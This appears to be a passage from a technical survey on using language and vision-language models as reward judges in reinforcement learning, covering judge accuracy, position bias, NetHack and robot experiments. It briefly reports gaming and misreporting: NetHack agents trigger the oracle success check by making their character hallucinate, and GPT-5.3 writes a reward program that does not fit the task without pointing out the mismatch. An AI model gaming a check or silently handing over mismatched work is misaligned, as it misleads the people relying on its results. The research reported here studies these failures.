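As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, so the flips weaken the preference without reversing it. At a flip rate of 40 percent, a perfect judge's preference falls from 100 to 60 percent.

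The order also stays the same when the reward model has to fit many observations together. If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each observation's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so the rewards follow the order of the win counts. For example, with five observations, a perfect judge and a flip rate of 30 percent, comparing every pair once gives the observations an average of 2.8, 2.4, 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2 wins, from best to worst. Without flips they would win 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the flips shrink the gaps but don't change the order.

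This result assumes that there are enough labels and that the reward model can represent the right order. If the flip rate rises from 30 to 40 percent, detecting the same preference with the same confidence takes four to five times as many labels. When the flip rate is constant, the labels also can't show how much better one observation is than another, because the judge errs as often on large differences as on small ones. Labels provide the extra information that Skalse and colleagues describe only if errors become rarer as the difference grows.

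Errors that depend on what an observation looks like can do more harm than random ones. Suppose the robot's arm hides the cube just before the cube reaches the hole, and the judge prefers an earlier image, with the cube in plain view, 80 percent of the time. The flip rate for this pair is above one half, so the preference changes sign. More labels only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order, and repeating the question doesn't help. Such a judge could be right about 95 percent of all pairs and still train the agent to stop just short of the goal, while a judge with 40 percent random errors might train it successfully.

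Lin and colleagues seem to have run into this problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. Their prompt asked the language models to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. Labels from Mixtral and Llama-3 8B then rewarded the robot for going ever faster instead of simply moving forward, and agents rewarded with the change in score did worse than those rewarded with the score itself. The researchers blame the prompt, although the stronger models handled it well. Relying on the judge's consistency doesn't prevent this problem, because a model can be consistently wrong. Overall label accuracy is therefore an incomplete measure of a judge, since it doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in the situations that matter.

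### Tasks without an order of states

All of this assumes that observations can be ordered from worse to better, which isn't possible in some tasks. Chen and colleagues built a small environment, RingWorld, in which an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Agents learned the task when trained on a relative reward, which compares the current observation with an earlier one, but failed when trained on an absolute reward, which gives each observation a single score.

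The failure occurs because no set of scores can make every clockwise move around a loop an improvement. Position 2 would have to score higher than position 1, position 3 higher than position 2, and so on, until position 1 had to score higher than the last position. Each position is preferred to the one behind it but not to the one ahead, so all are preferred equally often. The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits best when they all have the same score, which gives the agent as much reward for standing still as for running.

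Rewarding the change in an absolute score doesn't help when the task is to circle, because the changes around a full loop add up to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under potential-based shaping, single moves around a loop can earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping. The same property would have stopped the bicycle from circling.

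Chen and colleagues' relative reward comes from a network that takes two images and estimates the probability that the first is better. The network processes each image in the same way, then combines the results. It doesn't have to score images individually, so it can learn that every clockwise move is an improvement.

During practice, the program compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier, because consecutive images look almost identical. It runs the network twice. Let p⁺ be the estimated probability that the current image is better, with the current image first, and p⁻ the estimated probability that the earlier one is better, with the earlier image first. The relative reward is:

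- +1, if p⁺ > 0.52 and p⁻ < 0.48
- −1, if p⁻ > 0.52 and p⁺ < 0.48
- 0, otherwise

The two-way check matters because the network's two outputs can disagree. This is likely for similar images because Chen and colleagues count "no difference" as "the first is better" in the training data. For two nearly identical images, the network may therefore rate whichever comes first as better, and p⁺ and p⁻ could both be 0.6. The check makes the reward 0 in this case, while a rule that used only p⁺ would give the agent +1 for standing still. Removing the check clearly hurt performance across the researchers' other tasks, and replacing the network with differences between absolute scores also gave worse results.

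The relative reward is the same for small and large improvements and is not the change in any potential, so it does not protect against loops. Suppose an agent makes steady progress for 100 steps, falls back to the start in a single step, and begins again. For 16 steps after each fall, the earlier image looks better and the agent receives −1 per step. It receives +1 on each of the other 84 steps. The total reward is 68 per cycle, compared with zero for waiting at the goal.

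Outside RingWorld, Chen and colleagues average the relative reward with an absolute one, which reduces this incentive. If the absolute reward rises evenly from −1 at the start to 1 at the goal, the cycle averages 0.34 per step, while waiting at the goal earns 0.5. This may partly explain why the combination gave the best or nearly the best results on most of their benchmark tasks.

RingWorld is artificial, but walking and stirring pose the same difficulty, because a single image shows position but not movement. A hand-written reward can measure how far the agent moved in the right direction. A judge can do something similar if it sees motion, as people did when they compared short clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments.

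## How often the judge is right

The simplest way to check a judge is to give it pairs of observations whose order is known and count how often its answers match that order. Wang and colleagues did this for all seven of their tasks, using true-reward labels as the reference. On every task, the judge gave more correct labels than wrong ones. They also sorted the pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in true progress, such as how far a drawer was open or how close a ball was to the goal. As the difference grew, the judge gave more correct labels, fewer wrong ones and fewer answers of "no preference". This trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal.

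People also find similar images harder to compare, so this pattern isn't surprising. Because of it, any overall accuracy figure depends on how many of the pairs are similar. Suppose a judge is right about 95 percent of clearly different pairs and 55 percent of similar ones. Its overall accuracy is 87 percent if four in five pairs are clearly different, and 63 percent if only one in five is.

The known order can be debatable. The hand-written reward for Sweep Into is higher when the robot grips the cube, so a judge that looks only at the distance to the hole will sometimes count as wrong. Müller and Kudenko give a similar example with two images. In one, the robot has moved the object closer to its goal but lost hold of a handle. In the other, it still has a firm grip but has made less progress. Either could reasonably be called better. A single camera image may also not show enough to decide.

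Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, both from 2023. Most published training experiments use judges that are now one to three years old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Eight judges on ten tasks

Chen and colleagues compared more models, using 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks. For each task, they selected 50 pairs in which the second image was an improvement on the first, and 50 in which the first was better or there was no relevant difference. They call these labels "pseudo" ground truth. They counted an answer of "unsure" or "no difference" as "not an improvement".

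| Judge | Average accuracy | Lowest task | Highest task | Tasks at 0.55 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 2 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 5 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 6 |
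| Gemma 3 12B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 10 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was clearly the best judge, and the accuracy of the small open models varied widely from task to task. Phi-3.5 was right 90 percent of the time on milking a cow and shearing a sheep, but was close to chance on pushing a ball into a goal. With only 100 pairs, a judge that guesses will usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so many of the differences between the weaker models mean little.

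A judge can also score near 0.50 without guessing. A judge that gives the same answer every time scores exactly 0.50, which may be what Gemma 3 did on most tasks. A very cautious judge that recognizes 10 of the 50 improvements and answers "no difference" to everything else scores only 0.60, although every preference it expressed was correct. In training, a system that discards ties would get few but good labels from this judge.

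The published figures also combine results from several prompts. For moving a glass of water without spilling it, Gemini scored 0.70 with a prompt that has the model describe both images before choosing, and 0.58 when it answered immediately.

### Image order and camera view

Müller and Kudenko tested Ovis2, the judge that mostly chose the second image, on 100 images per task from episodes in which an expert policy completed the task. They showed it every combination of two images in both orders, for 10,000 comparisons. They counted the image with the object closer to its goal as better. If the object had not moved, they counted the image with the gripper closer to the object as better.

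Ovis2 was right 59 percent of the time about pressing a button and 55 percent about opening a window. It was right about 48 percent of the time on opening a drawer and opening a door, slightly below the 49.5 percent for always choosing the same position. These pairs were hard to judge because many images came from nearly the same moment.

Because every pair appeared in both orders, the published counts also let us calculate how often Ovis2 was right when it went against its habit of choosing the second image. In the window task, it chose the first image only 639 times, but about 90 percent of those choices were correct, so its labels contained useful information, though the bias hid most of it. In the drawer task, only about a third of its first-image choices were correct, so removing the bias would not have made it a good judge.

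Qwen3-VL, the 8-billion-parameter model that Müller and Kudenko used for a simulated kitchen, chose the two positions much more evenly. It was right 75 percent of the time about opening a microwave, 70 percent about turning on a burner and 60 percent about a light switch. The kitchen prompt also described the task at greater length, so these results may not be due to the model alone.

One way to detect position bias is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and keep only the labels that agree. *TASTE* (2026) tests this on graphic designs, using professional designers' preferences as the reference. Across six open models, 44 to 87 percent of verdicts favored the same position after the images were swapped. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55 to 66 percent of the time, compared with 51 to 54 percent on all pairs. The gain could be larger for robots because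 progress on a robot task is less subjective than taste in design, but the check doubles the number of queries.

The camera view also matters. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares views for GPT-5 and Gemini as sources of reward on ten simple Meta-World tasks. Agents succeeded most often when the model saw the current and previous images from an external camera. Adding the first image of the episode made the results worse, and so did adding a camera on the robot's wrist, probably because the gripper often blocks its view. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, the researchers had to try several camera settings to find tasks that their judges could handle, and grasping scenes remained difficult. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 3,000 examples of estimating progress from a single image, and found their estimates unreliable and very sensitive to viewpoint.

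### Grading whole episodes

*ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of off-the-shelf models on real robots, but it tests grading instead of comparison. Each of 22 models received a task description and a video of a whole episode, and scored the episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot.

Failures were hard to find, because most public robot data consists of successful demonstrations. The researchers created some by changing the instructions paired with successful videos. For example, a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They created others by cutting videos off early. The benchmark also includes 1,000 episodes from RoboArena, a collection of real attempts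 by robot policies that people had already scored. A person checked every example in the final test set.

The error is the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Error, all episodes | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B (trained for this purpose) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
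| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B (trained for this purpose) | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.49 | 1.83 |

Lee and colleagues trained the two RoboReward models on about 45,000 scored episodes, built in the same way as the benchmark, so the comparison somewhat favors these models. The other models date from 2025, and their errors varied widely between sets of robot data. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.28 on one set to 1.37 on another. A researcher therefore can't infer from a good average whether a model will work with a particular robot and camera.

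### Tests of current models

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a test that includes much newer models. The test uses 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks under learned policies, including their mistakes. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was undone. In one version, the model compared two observations from the same video to determine whether progress had risen or fallen from one second to the next.

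| Judge | Rises recognized | Falls recognized | Reported falls that were real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92% | 36% | 33% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 38% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 33% | 26% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 64% | 47% | 12% | 62% |

The overall accuracy is misleading here. The figures in the table imply that about 90 percent of the changes were rises, so a program that always answered "rising" would beat every model. If rises and falls counted equally, as improvements and non-improvements did in Chen and colleagues' test, the top three models would score only 62 to 64 percent. These lower scores don't show that they are worse judges than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which scored 82 percent, because images one second apart are much harder to compare than most of the pairs a training system would draw at random.

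The general-purpose models' accuracy also depended on the kind of mistake. They detected falls in progress after a robot dropped something far more often than other falls. When a robot put an object down neatly in the wrong place, they flagged a fall barely more often than at any other moment. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like progress to anyone who doesn't check it against the instruction. An agent could easily learn to make this mistake, since the movement is almost the same as the correct one.

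The models did better when they judged whole episodes. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw a video's frames in order, it gave the highest final score to the most complete of several attempts at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would have been right less than half the time. The ability to judge whole episodes is fairly separate from the ability to detect changes within them. RoboReward was among the best at filtering out poor episodes, but its 4-billion-parameter version recognized only 4 percent of decreases in progress, partly because a five-point scale is too coarse to register small changes.

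More than a third of the single-camera views in these videos didn't show enough to judge the task fully. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, and none gave a warning when the important view was missing. A training system that relies on one camera would use the evaluators' guesses as rewards.

Models may miss failures because they are biased toward predicting success. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards at each step for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that rewarded any change in the pixels between frames, and did not point out the mismatch. To counter this, the researchers first have a model describe the video without being told the task, and then have it score the description against an explicit definition of success.

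The judge's rankings were scored with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of episodes ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the two-step method raised tau from 0.49 to 0.63. Across 28 models, more capable ones generally scored higher. Gemini 4 Argon reached 0.73, which means it ranked about 87 percent of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

This suggests that newer judges will make fewer mistakes, at least about whole episodes. RL-VLM-F gives the judge two images in random order without indicating which came later, so the judge can't favor the later image by default. Its mistakes about failures might therefore be less one-sided than those in Liang and colleagues' test.

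### What accuracy is enough

No single accuracy threshold applies to all systems, partly because the comparisons change in difficulty during training. At first, the agent's images show attempts ranging from hopeless to promising, and even a mediocre judge can provide useful guidance. Once the agent can usually bring the cube close to the hole, further learning depends on the small differences between almost finished and finished, where judges are least reliable. The average accuracy may still look good because the saved images include easy pairs from early in training.

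The reward that Wang and colleagues' system learned generally rose during episodes in which an expert completed the task, but with many small dips. It was highest when the task was most complete for the drawer and ball tasks, but not for Sweep Into. Agents trained on the Sweep Into reward still did well.

Chen and colleagues tested the link more directly by training agents with three different judges and keeping everything else the same. In the table, the first number is the judge's accuracy with the prompt used in training, and the second is the agents' success rate, both in percent.

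| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Phi-3.5 | MiniCPM-o 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 91 / 100 | 50 / 67 | 50 / 100 |
| Straighten a rope | 82 / 100 | 59 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Move a glass of water | 58 / 100 | 50 / 33 | 44 / 67 |
| Push a ball into a goal | 73 / 100 | 52 / 100 | 53 / 100 |
| Sweep Into | 87 / 100 | 69 / 100 | 54 / 100 |
| Open a drawer | 84 / 100 | 54 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Fight a spider | 82 / 85 | 63 / 83 | 53 / 52 |
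| Milk a cow | 78 / 95 | 90 / 81 | 72 / 43 |
| Shear a sheep | 80 / 70 | 90 / 53 | 72 / 33 |
| Hunt a cow | 76 / 52 | 66 / 37 | 53 / 19 |

On the four Minecraft tasks, the judge with the highest average accuracy produced the best agents, and the one with the lowest produced the worst. Phi-3.5 was more accurate than Gemini on milking and shearing, however, but its agents did no better on those tasks. On the six control and robot tasks, accuracy made surprisingly little difference. For example, agents learned to push the ball into the goal every time with judges that were 52 and 53 percent accurate.

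This is probably partly because the success rates are generous. They come from the best checkpoint of each of three runs, with five test episodes per run, and the gripper starts close to the object in the Meta-World tasks. A biased or cautious judge can also provide more information than its accuracy suggests, as Ovis2 did in the window task. These results therefore don't show that a judge that guesses is good enough.

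Lee and colleagues found a stronger connection. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to score episodes of three simulated robot tasks, saved it at several stages of training, and used each version to reward an agent. The accuracy of the scores correlated with the agents' performance at 0.83. But most of these judges were versions of one model with different amounts of training. Unrelated models can have the same average error and make very different mistakes, so the correlation may be weaker among them.

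The same ranking held in a small test on a physical robot arm, with each success rate measured over 20 trials. On the task of moving a toy monkey onto a towel, training raised the success rate from 5 percent to 75 percent when a person gave the rewards, 50 percent with RoboReward 8B and 10 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general-purpose model. On the task of opening a drawer, the rate rose from 10 percent to 90 percent with a person's rewards, 80 percent with RoboReward and 45 percent with Gemini. Gemini's error on the benchmark was about a third larger than RoboReward's, but on the towel task its rewards raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, compared with 45 for RoboReward's.

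To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the judge with a program that knew the correct order and reversed a fixed share of the labels at random. Their agents had to open a door and received a sparse reward for success plus the discounted change in the learned score. Learning became faster once 60 percent of the labels were correct, and faster still as accuracy rose. When fewer than half were correct, agents at first tended to do worse than with the sparse reward alone. They still learned the task eventually, even when every label was wrong, because adding the change in score to the reward does not change which policy is best. A real judge may need to be more accurate than this program because its errors are partly systematic.

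How a system uses the labels can matter more than a few points of accuracy. On the burner task, Qwen3-VL was right 70 percent of the time, well above the 60 percent that had been enough in the door experiment. Agents learned faster from the sparse reward plus the change in the learned score than from the sparse reward alone, but adding the learned score itself to the sparse reward interfered with learning the task.

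## Training from text: the NetHack experiments

### Why NetHack suits the method

A judge that reads text avoids the camera problems of the robot experiments, and NetHack produces its own text. Its short messages report good events, such as killing a monster; bad events, such as starving; and neutral events, such as bumping into a wall. The messages leave out most of what is on the screen but usually mention important events.

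Judging also requires knowledge of the game. Klissarov and colleagues prompted two candidate models to describe NetHack. Llama 2 70B correctly described the player's goal, which is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon, and many of the game's rules. FLAN-T5 XXL, an earlier model, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

Researchers can use NetHack's in-game score as the hand-written reward for comparison. The agent's reward is the change in score at each step, which makes it fairly dense, and past competitions ranked agents by their scores. But unlike Meta-World's dense rewards, the score was designed to rate players rather than to train agents. An agent trained on it is therefore easier to beat than one trained on a reward designed for learning.

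### An agent that never received the score

Klissarov and colleagues tested Motif on five tasks. In the first, the agent has to get the highest possible score. The other four have sparse rewards. The agent receives 50 points for reaching the second, third or fourth level of the dungeon, or for finding the oracle, a character who lives at least five levels down.

For each task, the experiments compared agents trained on the task's own reward, on the judge's reward alone, and on a weighted sum of the two, with ten runs of each. They also tested adding a novelty bonus to the task's reward. The best known of these bonuses, random network distillation (RND), is larger for observations that a small network predicts badly, which tend to be new.

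On the score task, agents trained only on the judge's reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. As far as Klissarov and colleagues knew, nobody had shown this before on a complex task with a fairly dense reward. Agents trained on both rewards scored higher still. The two rewards worked best at similar weights, and as the weight of the score increased, performance fell to that of agents trained on the score alone. RND and two other novelty bonuses brought no clear improvement, although the researchers tried several weights for each.

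The judge's reward helped more on the harder sparse tasks. Reaching the second level is easy enough that the judge's reward only sped up learning, and agents with RND did better in the end. On the third and fourth levels, agents trained on the task's reward never succeeded, with or without RND. Agents trained on the judge's reward alone often did, and adding the task's reward raised their success rate further.

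On the oracle task, agents that received both rewards succeeded about 30 percent of the time, while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But most of these agents rarely left the first level. They had learned to trigger the success check by making their character hallucinate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms had not discovered this trick. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the check to exclude it, agents still found the oracle, but less often.

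### Why the judge's reward did better than the score

Klissarov and colleagues give two main reasons. The first is that the judge rewards events that usually lead to progress, even if they earn no points. Some of the messages it rates highest report that a door opens, the player finds a hidden passage, or a boulder moves out of the way. An agent trained on the score has to learn by trial and error that an open door can lead to gold and monsters much later. Discounting also shrinks the value of those later points, while the judge's reward arrives immediately.

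This makes the reward resemble a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current situation onward. A value function is a natural choice of potential for the shaping method of Ng and colleagues. But Motif gives the agent the estimate itself, not the change in it, so the method's guarantee that an agent can't gain reward by going in circles doesn't apply. Motif has to rely on its rule that reduces the reward for repeated messages to prevent this.

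The second reason is survival. Agents trained on the score hurried down the stairs because each new level brings points and more gold. They met dangerous monsters before they were strong enough to fight them. Agents trained on the judge's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards used these fighting skills to go deeper and collect more gold, but their lives were somewhat shorter.

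A more unusual difference is how the agents treated the pet that each character starts with. Agents trained on the score killed it 99.4 percent of the time, because doing so earns points and keeps the pet from killing monsters the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on the judge's reward killed it about 33 percent of the time, though this figure varied a lot between runs.

These explanations are plausible, but they come from observing the finished agents, so we don't know how much each one contributed to the higher scores. One experiment isolates the judge's contribution. Klissarov and colleagues gave some agents a reward of 1 for every message instead of the judge's reward. These agents made no meaningful progress on the oracle task, the hardest one, so rewarding every message is not enough, at least on that task.

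Zheng and colleagues built a much cruder reward that uses no judge. They represented each word as a list of numbers, added up the lists for a message, and measured how closely the total matched the total for a sentence describing the goal. With the same reduction for repeated messages, this reward matched or came close to Motif's results on the score task and three sparse tasks.

The similarity reward worked poorly for more complex goals. Zheng and colleagues trained some agents to collect gold without killing monsters, and others to kill monsters without collecting gold. The two goal descriptions share many words, and the similarity reward produced agents that behaved almost identically. Agents trained with a language model as the judge followed their different goals.

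### Hints and the size of the judge

By default, the similarity reward used Motif's hint about monsters, gold and stairs as its goal sentence. All three raise the score, so a person had effectively summarized part of the hand-written reward in words. To find out how much this helped, Klissarov and colleagues removed the hint and had the judge infer the goal from its own knowledge. Agents trained only on the resulting reward still did well on the score task, but agents trained with the hint scored considerably higher.

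Changing the hint also changes what the agents do. The table compares agents trained with three different hints to agents trained without one.

| Hint to the judge | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold and avoid fights | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fight monsters | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The hint about descending may have had a small effect because agents without a hint already looked for the stairs. Code could also reward gold or kills directly, since NetHack makes both easy to measure, but with a hint the judge also rewards things that help with the goal. When asked to prefer gold, for example, it gave more reward for messages about doors, presumably because there might be gold behind them.

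The effect of the judge's size depended on the model generation. With Llama 2, agents reached the third level more often when the judge was larger, and they found the oracle far more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter judge than with the 7- or 13-billion one. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8- and 70-billion versions on the score and oracle tasks. By 2024, a small model seems to have been good enough to judge short messages from the early game. Today's much stronger models might therefore add little here unless they also receive more information about each situation.

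### Taking the score out of the data

Zheng and colleagues object that Motif relied on recordings of agents trained on the game score even for the sparse tasks, where the point is to do without a dense reward. Motif's most striking result therefore also depended on a hand-written reward, although the agents trained with Motif never received the score.

The recordings may not have needed to come from good players. Klissarov and colleagues discarded every pair that included an observation from an episode scoring above a limit. Lowering the limit to 700 points barely affected the agents, but at 400 points their performance collapsed. Only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained at 400 points, so the cause could have been weak play in the recordings or too few labels. The agents in this experiment also received the score during training, so the results don't show how an agent would do with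 the judge's reward alone.

ONI is a cleaner test because its judge labels only what the agent itself encounters. Zheng and colleagues trained agents for 2 billion steps, with five runs per task. Agents that received only the task's reward did reasonably well on the score task but failed completely at reaching the third and fourth levels and at finding the oracle. The best version of ONI matched Motif on every task except the oracle, where it still did fairly well. So an agent can learn from a judge without data from a score-trained agent.

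The researchers also trained agents on ONI's reward alone and measured their experience level, dungeon depth, gold and number of places explored. The best version beat Motif on three of the four measures. The researchers didn't report these agents' scores, so this isn't an exact repeat of Motif's result, but it makes it unlikely that Motif succeeded only because of its recordings. ONI's reward still had one link to the score, because its judge received the same hint as Motif's.

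*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) instead collects its first observations with an agent that explores without a task, looking for situations in which several models' predictions of what will happen next differ. The experiments use MiniHack, a toolkit for building small tasks out of NetHack, such as finding a key to open a chest. GPT-4 compares images from this exploration and chooses the more interesting one, so the system needs neither a score nor text messages. A second agent trained partly on these judgments interacted with more of the useful objects. The method depends on the first agent finding something worth comparing, which took 500,000 steps in these small dungeons and could be much harder in the full game.

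### Comparisons and yes-or-no labels

ONI also provides a rare test of whether the judge needs to compare observations at all. Zheng and colleagues built three versions:

- **Table:** the program looks up the judge's label for each message, helpful or unhelpful.
- **Classifier:** a network learns from the same yes-or-no labels and gives any message, including a new one, a reward of 1 or 0.
- **Comparisons:** a reward model learns from preference labels, as in Motif.

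*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide long tasks into parts, argues that a language model may recognize success reliably but often can't estimate how valuable a situation is relative to all the alternatives. This is a good reason to use comparisons, which make finer distinctions than the classifier does. The classifier, for instance, gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds.

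In the experiments, comparisons brought no significant gain over the classifier, which was slightly but consistently better than the table. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the tasks are too limited, because they take place at the very beginning of the game, where agents see only a small fraction of all possible messages. Many useful messages, such as "You find a hidden passage", also appear repeatedly. The researchers expect comparisons to be more useful where observations are more varied.

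The three versions differed in other ways, which makes the result harder to interpret. The prompt for yes-or-no labels included four worked examples, while the prompt for comparisons had none. Comparing pairs also took longer, so the judge produced fewer labels. The reward model for comparisons read the game's state as well as the message. Comparisons might have done better with worked examples and as many labels. Still, asking the judge a simple question about one message was enough to match Motif on most of these tasks.

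### Longer training

In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) found that agents with Motif's reward still scored higher than agents trained on the score alone after 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks per run. Such long runs help test whether the advantage of the judge's reward is temporary, since agents trained on the score alone might just learn more slowly and eventually catch up.

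The Motif experiments also included a hand-written addition to the score. A player who stays healthy lives longer, so the addition rewarded gaining health, with several weights tested. Motif's reward helped but this one didn't, probably because fighting and exploring reduce health, so the extra reward discouraged both.

The same health reward became useful when Henaff and colleagues changed the learning algorithm. Their system, SOL, learns one policy that maximizes the score and another that maximizes health, while a controller learns when to switch between them. SOL did much better than ordinary agents that received both rewards at once. Adding Motif's reward to the score policy improved results further and set a new record on the score task.

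Most NetHack experiments use the Monk, a character that fights well without weapons and so avoids much of the game's difficulty. Henaff and colleagues repeated their experiments with a Ranger and an Archaeologist. Scores were much lower, but SOL again did better than the other methods, with or without Motif's reward. Two simple hand-written rewards used with a better algorithm can therefore do better than a language model's reward used with an ordinary one.

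### Harder goals

The score covers only a small part of what a player can do in NetHack. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) set more specific goals, such as finding the Gnomish Mines (a side branch of the dungeon) or reaching Delphi (where the oracle lives). It started from five skills: exploring, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to identify cursed items. Each skill had its own reward, derived from comparisons by Llama 3.1 70B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the code that decides when to use each skill. For a new goal, the larger model writes new code, and the agent needs no further training.

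The table gives success rates in percent. Unlike MaestroMotif, the other three methods trained a separate agent for every goal.

| Goal | MaestroMotif | Motif | Similarity to the goal text | Task reward plus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46 | 9 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Delphi | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Minetown | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these goals, a single reward from the judge was only slightly better than the hand-written rewards, and both mostly failed. MaestroMotif's advantage comes largely from dividing the goals into skills. People helped considerably with this by choosing the skills, describing when each should start and stop, and suggesting how to alternate them during training.

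The agents failed to learn most of the skills when they practiced each one in separate episodes. An agent that never reaches a shop, for example, has no chance to trade and be rewarded for it. When the agents practiced all the skills within the same episodes, exploring and taking the stairs brought them to the shops and altars where they could learn the others.

Messages alone also no longer gave the judge enough information, so Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues added the character's dungeon and experience levels and showed the judge what had changed over the last 100 steps. The observations came from a Motif agent and from recordings of human games, so this system also depended on existing play, and the score had indirectly shaped some of that play.

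These experiments also raise doubts about the score as a measure of success. Agents trained to maximize it, and one trained to imitate an expert, collected many points but rarely reached these places or traded with anyone. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language models to play NetHack, still uses the score as the reward, but its main measure of success is a scale of progress based on games played by people.

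## Training from images: simulated control, Minecraft and physical robots

Robot tasks don't produce text messages as NetHack does, so the model has to compare images. In a simulator, researchers can still compute the hand-written reward and compare it directly with the model's, which they usually can't do on a physical robot.

### Seven simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues trained agents with RL-VLM-F on seven tasks, with five runs each. One task was balancing a pole on a cart. Three were from Meta-World (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and Sweep Into), and three were from SoftGym (folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it). Gemini-Pro was the judge for every task except cloth folding, which used GPT-4V. All agents used the same learning algorithm with the same settings, so only the reward differed.

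On six of the seven tasks, agents trained with the judge's labels did at least as well as agents trained with true-reward labels. The exception was cloth folding, which had only 500 labels, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for the other tasks, so the judge's mistakes were less likely to average out.

The researchers also trained agents directly on the hand-written dense reward and on a sparse one. They report that RL-VLM-F's final performance matched the hand-written reward's on most tasks, which is a stronger result than matching true-reward labels.

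On Sweep Into, the judge's labels led to better agents than true-reward labels did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the grip term in the hand-written reward is responsible, and the formula shows how it could be. Suppose that in one image the gripper holds the cube firmly but has hardly moved it (cage 0.9, near 0.1), and in another the cube lies loose, almost at the hole (cage 0.1, near 0.9). The hand-written reward is 2.0 for the first image and 0.4 for the second, so the true-reward label favors the first. A judge that looks for the smallest distance between cube and hole should choose the second. The judge also could not reward the grip, because the robot was transparent in its images.

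The grip term should cause fewer problems for an agent trained directly on the hand-written reward. That agent receives 10 when the cube reaches the hole and at most 4 anywhere else, so finishing earns clearly more than continuing to grip the cube. True-reward labels still rank gripping above not gripping, but they don't record how much larger the reward for finishing is. The researchers did not test this explanation, for example by removing the grip term and training again.

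The experimental setup helped the agents considerably. In Meta-World, the robot was transparent and the gripper started near the object. In SoftGym's cloth task, the gripper already held the corner, and the agent only chose where to put it down. In the rope task, two grippers already held the ends. In the water task, the glass could only slide along a line. In all seven tasks, the policy also received exact measurements from the simulator, such as the positions of 64 points on the cloth.

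### Ten tasks against hand-written rewards

Chen and colleagues compared their system, VLM-AR3L, with dense and sparse hand-written rewards on ten tasks. Six were from Wang and colleagues, whose cloth task was left out, and four were in Minecraft. VLM-AR3L averages an absolute reward and a relative one, both learned from labels by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues also ran RL-VLM-F with labels from the same model.

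On the six control tasks, each of these rewards led to a success rate of 1.00. Agents could learn these tasks from the sparse reward, without a dense reward from any source, so the result is weak evidence that the judge's reward is as good as the dense one.

Perfect scores are also easier to reach because each result comes from an agent's best checkpoint, tested on only five episodes. For example, an agent whose success rate stays at 60 percent has about an 80 percent chance of succeeding in all five episodes at least once if it is tested at 20 checkpoints.

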